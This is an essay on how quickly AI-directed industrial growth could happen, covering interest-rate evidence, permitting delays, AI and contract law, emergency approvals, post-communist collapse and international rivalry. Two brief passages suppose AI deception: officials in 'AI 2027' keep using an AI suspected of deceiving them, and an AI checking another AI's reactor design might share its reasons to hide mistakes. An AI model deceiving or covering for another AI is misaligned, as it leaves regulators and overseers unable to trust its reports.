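Investors have money at stake, so their behaviour gives another test of whether explosive growth is coming. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed this test in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect AI to kill them. In both cases lenders would demand a higher real (inflation-adjusted) interest rate.

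Ramsey's model of saving, rearranged, gives the size of the effect:

real interest rate = ρ + η × growth of consumption

The symbols mean the same as before. If the discount rate ρ is 1% and η is 1, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives a rate of 31%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also found that real interest rates tend to be higher where forecasters expect faster growth, which supports the theory. From 2023 to 2025, the real return on 30-year US government bonds was mostly between 1 and 3%, far below 31%.

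Low interest rates are good evidence that investors don't consider explosive growth likely, but investors could still think there is a small chance of it. Suppose people normally expect to consume 20% more in ten years, but think there is some chance of consuming ten times as much. With η at 1, a 50% chance of the tenfold rise would add 5.8 percentage points to the ten-year interest rate. A 10% chance would add only 0.9 points, which would be easy to confuse with the effect of government borrowing.

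People who expected AI to take their jobs, and expected none of the gains, would save more, which would push interest rates down. The test also depends on how well investors understand AI. If hardly any of them had thought about automated factories, interest rates would stay low until the factories started to appear.

Interest rates on government debt are relevant to physical growth as well as consumption. If investors believed that an automated factory would soon pay for itself every year or two, few would lend to the government at 2%. The 8.3% return on capital in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario may be too low for the same reason. Korinek and colleagues note that the model doesn't link the return to growth, and that such a link could raise the return substantially.

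### Do they disagree about technology or economics?

Binder argues that slow-growth forecasts assume incomplete automation. This assumption explains much of the gap between them and faster forecasts. In the Anthropic Institute's model, changing only the assumptions about AI and its effects on workers raises the gain in GDP from 1.6% to 32%. With the extreme scenario's AI, the gain ranges from 21% to 43% depending on how easily investors can supply capital. The assumptions about AI matter more, although they include how quickly people adopt it as well as what it can do.

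Jones also expects growth to accelerate sharply if machines take over the vast majority of weak links. In his fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts at least 30% by then, mainly because its author expects automation sooner. The arrival of reliable robots for repair, construction and chip-making would help settle this disagreement more than a better estimate of the elasticity of substitution.

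Binder's reply works less well against Moll and Imas. They accept that AI will become extremely capable, and several of their objections would remain even if machines could do every task. Customers might prefer human services, owners might consume their profits, and firms might not invest without buyers. Better robots wouldn't determine how much people save or what they want to buy. But a preference for human services would limit GDP much more than it would limit the number of factories, while a low rate of saving would slow the growth of both.

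The 3.5% growth forecast by economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey is the hardest to reconcile with Binder, because they were asked to assume that robots could do all the work in automated factories. If the economists are right, something must stop the owners of those factories from building many more of them. Weak links in production can explain only part of this, since the robots could do most of the work. Permits, safety rules, property rights and public opposition could explain more of it.

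## How quickly could laws and institutions change?

A fast build-out needs permits, grid connections, land, clear liability rules and a legal way for AI to sign contracts and control assets. It would also disrupt wages, along with the taxes and pensions that depend on them, and change who owns the economy. Slow permits would delay construction, and a breakdown in wages or public finances could reduce output or turn voters against the build-out.

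### Permits and grid connections today

Environmental impact statements are the most thorough reviews that American agencies carry out. Those issued in 2024 took a median of 2.2 years, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). The Center for Progressive Reform argues that environmental review is rarely the main cause of delay, since up to 98% of federal decisions avoid a full statement, but many of those decisions are minor. Large power lines can take much longer than the median. SunZia, a line from New Mexico to Arizona, took about 15 years to get its federal permits.

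Lawsuits can add years even when they fail. Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) cites a Resources for the Future study of projects that needed full environmental impact statements. Opponents took nearly a third of the solar projects and half of the wind projects to court. Challenged projects took 53 months to start operating, compared with 38 for the others. A separate Breakthrough Institute study of appeals found that agencies won 71% of the cases about energy projects, but the litigation delayed those projects by 3.9 years on average. That delay is longer than the 15-month difference in the first study partly because the second study covers only disputes that reached an appeals court.

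American power projects completed in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years after requesting a grid connection, down from 5.5, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). Many of the requests ahead of them were speculative. The American Public Power Association reports that 13% of the capacity that joined the queue between 2000 and 2020 was running by the end of 2025, while developers had withdrawn 75%. Withdrawals can force grid operators to redo studies for the remaining projects.

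The European Commission said in 2022 that permits in the European Union took up to nine years for wind farms and up to four and a half years for solar farms. A 2023 directive limited permitting to one year in designated areas and two years elsewhere on land, though governments often miss such deadlines. The energy think tank Ember found in 2025 that new data centres in Europe's main hubs waited seven to ten years for a grid connection.

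China is much faster than the United States. In 2018 its government set a target of cutting the time for all the approvals a construction project needs from more than 200 working days to 120. In May 2025, developers connected about 93 gigawatts of solar panels, including rooftop panels, rushing to finish before pricing rules changed. The United States takes nearly two years to add that much generating capacity from all sources.

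American permitting may speed up under the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on 3 December 2026. Opponents now have 150 days to challenge an environmental review, instead of up to six years, and must have raised the issue during the public comment period. If a court finds a flaw, the project can continue while the agency corrects it. The law also gives the federal government more power to approve large transmission lines (Geman, 2026, *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*).

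Senators published the bill only nine weeks before it became law, but Heatmap News' *13 Thoughts About the Permitting Reform Law* (2026) notes that Senator Joe Manchin had first demanded permitting reform in 2022. Agencies have until June 2027 to rewrite their procedures, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) warns that they need more money to do this well.

### Can an AI sign a contract?

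The law already lets software make contracts. Under a model law from 1999 that 49 American states have adopted, two computer programs can form a contract that binds the people or companies using them, even if no person reviews it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

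An AI can't own a factory, but a company can own one and let an AI run it, so AI systems could direct investment without legal personhood. Liability is a more likely cause of delay. Insurers would have no accident records for the first automated building crews, so they might charge a lot or refuse to cover them. New liability rules can take years. The EU's updated law on defective products, which covers software, applies from 9 December 2026, more than four years after the Commission proposed it.

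### How far can an emergency shorten approval?

Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines, is the best-known case of fast approval. Vaccines had usually taken about ten years to develop, and the fastest had taken about four. The government announced the programme in May 2020, and regulators authorised the first vaccine on 11 December, 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

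The programme saved time by paying companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, while regulators reviewed data as they arrived. Pfizer, which had a purchase agreement but paid for its own development, applied for authorisation on 20 November and received it three weeks later, whereas a standard review takes about ten months. But regulators still required large trials and a median of two months of follow-up after the final dose, a wait that nobody could shorten.

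The government also already had the powers it needed. In 2004 Congress had created emergency authorisation for unapproved medicines, and in 2005 it had protected their makers from most lawsuits. An economy-wide build-out would need exemptions from many more laws, and Congress would have to pass most of those exemptions first.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Germany's parliament let officials skip environmental impact assessments for some gas terminals, and builders finished the first new jetty in 194 days. The exemption had a narrow purpose that most people supported.

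Approval also didn't guarantee that people would get vaccinated. American officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020, but only about three million had received a dose by then. By mid-2022, when vaccines had been free and plentiful for a year, about a third of Americans still hadn't completed the initial course.

### Old arrangements can fail before new ones work

Poland's parliament passed the main laws for a market economy in about two weeks in December 1989. National output then fell by more than 15% in two years and took until about 1996 to recover. Russia's output fell by roughly 40% between 1990 and 1998, though official figures missed some private business.

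In *Disorganization* (1997), the economists Olivier Blanchard and Michael Kremer argued that part of the collapse happened because ending central planning broke supply chains before firms had found new partners. Suppose ten suppliers each make one part of a tractor, and each part adds 1 to the tractor's value.

1. Under central planning, every supplier has to deliver, so the chain produces 10.
2. When planning ends, each supplier can take other work, worth anything between 0 and 1. Making the tractor is still the best use of all ten.
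3. The tractor factory doesn't know what other offers each supplier has, and suppliers have a reason to exaggerate. It therefore offers them all the same price.
4. A higher price keeps more suppliers but leaves less profit. The most profitable price is 10/11, or about 0.91, so each supplier has a 9% chance of having a better offer and leaving.
5. If one leaves, the factory can't make the tractor, and the other nine have to take whatever other work they can get.

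The chance that all ten suppliers stay is (10/11)¹⁰, or 39%. On average, output falls from 10 to 7.1, even though nobody has lost any skills or machines. With only one supplier, output would fall by an eighth, so longer chains are more fragile.

Blanchard and Kremer found that output fell most for goods with the most complex production processes. The effect seemed stronger in the former Soviet Union than in Central Europe. Tight credit and the collapse of trade between former communist countries also reduced output, so disorganisation explains only part of the loss.

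An industrial explosion could cause similar trouble. If investors outbid everyone else for machinery, as Binder expects, a transformer maker might sell its whole output to robot factories, leaving hospitals and water companies unable to replace broken transformers. The danger is smaller in today's United States than it was in Russia, because most firms can find other suppliers and courts enforce contracts. The danger is greatest for products that only a few companies make.

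China avoided much of this disruption in the 1980s. Factories still had to deliver their planned quotas at official prices, but they could sell anything extra in markets. A government could protect essential supplies during an AI-directed boom in the same way, by requiring manufacturers to keep serving existing customers and letting investors bid only for additional output.

Public finances would be harder to protect. Income and payroll taxes provide more than four-fifths of American federal revenue, and most of that comes from wages. If machines replaced workers, the government would have to tax profits or own shares in the machines, at a time when many more people needed support.

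Governments can send people money quickly once they agree to. In March 2020 the US Congress approved payments of up to $1,200 per adult, and the first arrived about two weeks later because the tax authority already had many people's bank details. Permanent changes usually take longer. A 1983 law raised the full retirement age for US Social Security pensions from 65 to 67, but so gradually that the first people with a retirement age of 67 will reach it in 2027.

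### Reform under occupation

The American occupation of Japan after 1945 changed property ownership and politics much faster than most democracies do. Women got the vote in December 1945. American officials drafted a new constitution in about a week in February 1946, and it took effect in May 1947. By 1950 the Japanese government had bought about a third of the country's farmland from landlords and sold it to tenants at prices that inflation had made very low.

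The occupiers of Japan could carry out land reform without winning an election or persuading the landlords, because the country had surrendered and its old leaders had lost their authority. They also relied on institutions that still worked. Japanese officials had been planning land reform themselves, and more than 10,000 local committees, with seats reserved for tenants, decided which fields to transfer.

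Even the army occupying Japan didn't get everything it wanted. In 1948 the occupation authorities listed 325 companies as possible targets for break-up, but they split up fewer than 20, partly because the US government had begun to care more about Japan's recovery. Officials drafted a constitution in a week without computers, so faster drafting by AI would save little time. A superintelligence would need authority comparable to the occupation's to change who owns land and companies as quickly, and most people would not want it to have that.

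### Will organisations or rivals set the pace?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that adoption can go only as fast as people and organisations can change, and that safety requirements slow it in high-stakes work. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Hospitals have also learned to be careful. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it.

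Binder replies that AI workers would be more like newly arrived skilled labourers than a new kind of machine. A labourer who can read the manual and ask questions takes an employer less work to introduce than an electric motor does. Investors could also build new automated factories without reorganising old ones. This argument is good for factories but weaker for hospitals, power grids and other places where a mistake could kill people and a regulator has to be convinced first.

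Binder also calls a few years of slow adoption a "rounding error", since no one knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for predicting the year the economy will be transformed. But if we measure from when the technology is ready, three years of slow adoption would turn a four-year doubling into a seven-year one.

Binder and Kokotajlo argue that competition would make restraint hard to sustain. If the United States banned the robots and China didn't, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from going ahead. In *AI 2027*, American officials keep using an AI that they suspect of deceiving them, because China is only a few months behind.

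Rivalry already helps governments justify faster building. President Trump presented the new permitting law as a way to compete with China, according to One News Page's *Trump signs energy and infrastructure permitting reform bill at Interior Department* (2026). But countries sometimes give up a profitable technology. The EU has allowed its farmers to grow very few genetically modified crops, though other countries have planted them widely since the 1990s. The EU could keep these limits because the crops didn't make its rivals several times stronger.

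The pressure might also build more slowly than Binder suggests. He points out that if output doubles every year, a two-year head start gives a country four times its rival's production. But in his conversion model, electricity takes about four years to double the first time, so a two-year lead at the start would give a country only about 1.4 times as much electricity as its rival. Weapons output could grow sooner because machinery expands first. Governments might still have a few years to negotiate an agreement before one side was far ahead. Kokotajlo's later scenario, *AI 2040*, depends on such an agreement between the United States and China.

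In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world*, Davidson and MacAskill consider whether authoritarian states could win the industrial race even if they lose the race to AGI. China's short approval times support this idea, and a government that can ignore objectors can also hold down consumption. But officials in such states may be afraid to report bad news, which contributed to the famine during the Great Leap Forward. Authoritarian governments also sometimes give in to protests. In 2016, the Chinese city of Lianyungang suspended plans for a nuclear reprocessing plant after residents demonstrated.

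MacAskill and Moorhouse worry more that governments would make decisions too fast. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they imagine the events of the last century happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. If technology alone sped up, it would be as though people were awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. AI advisers could help, but elections and court terms would still follow their usual calendars. An economy that doubled every year would grow 16-fold during one four-year American presidential term.

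### The dispute over data centres

The public might react to an AI-directed boom as it has to data centres. Many Americans blame data centres for higher electricity bills, and residents have opposed them over noise and their use of water and land. In 2025 the research project Data Center Watch estimated that local opposition had blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion. That was a small share of the industry's investment. Developers could often build elsewhere, but they would have fewer alternative sites if every region faced the same boom.

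Concern about electricity bills affected the new permitting law, which includes provisions to make data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need. Business groups, renewable energy companies and many unions supported the law. Opponents ran a website called No Dirty Data Center Deal to track how members of Congress voted. Before the vote, *Legal Scholars Raise New Alarms About BAAJA* (Camacho, 2026) criticised the bill's provisions on data centres and community input. *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the House passed it by 249 votes to 176, with 165 Democrats and 11 Republicans against. House Democratic leaders said the bill "undermines tribal sovereignty" and weakens the courts' power to review projects.

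The law shows that a divided country can still agree to build faster, particularly if those who benefit have to pay the costs. It doesn't settle local disputes, because towns and counties still control most zoning. The stakes would also be higher in an industrial explosion, since full automation could take people's jobs, whereas a nearby data centre might raise their electricity bills.

Voters would also have time to object. If electricity took four years to double, Americans would elect a new House of Representatives twice during the first doubling. By then many people might have lost work, while few would have seen much benefit from factories that mostly made machines for other factories.

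### What could a superintelligence speed up?

Paperwork would be the easiest part to speed up. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's PermitAI project has assembled the largest public collection of federal environmental review documents, according to the Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026). A superintelligence could learn from these records and write a new review in days. Agencies have traditionally given the public at least 45 days to comment on a draft, then waited 30 days after the final version before making a decision. If everything else took a month, a review that now takes 2.2 years could take three and a half months. Some projects would still need a year of wildlife surveys, because birds migrate only in certain seasons.

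Grid studies could also become much faster, and operators have begun to use AI for them. A superintelligence could negotiate with thousands of landowners at once and offer each a different price or route. Cameras and sensors could inspect every weld instead of a sample.

None of this would force a landowner to sell or a legislature to pass a law. But even the hardest legal changes can be quick when people broadly agree. In 1971, the American states took 100 days to ratify the constitutional amendment that lowered the voting age to 18. AI could help people find compromises, but it could also write persuasive arguments for every side of a dispute and help opponents file better lawsuits.

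Courts and regulators could use AI to read evidence faster, but people would have to trust the results. Suppose a superintelligence designed a new kind of reactor that no human engineer fully understood. A regulator could ask another AI to check the design, but a copy of the same system might make the same mistakes or have the same reasons to hide them. Testing a real reactor would give better evidence but would take months or years.
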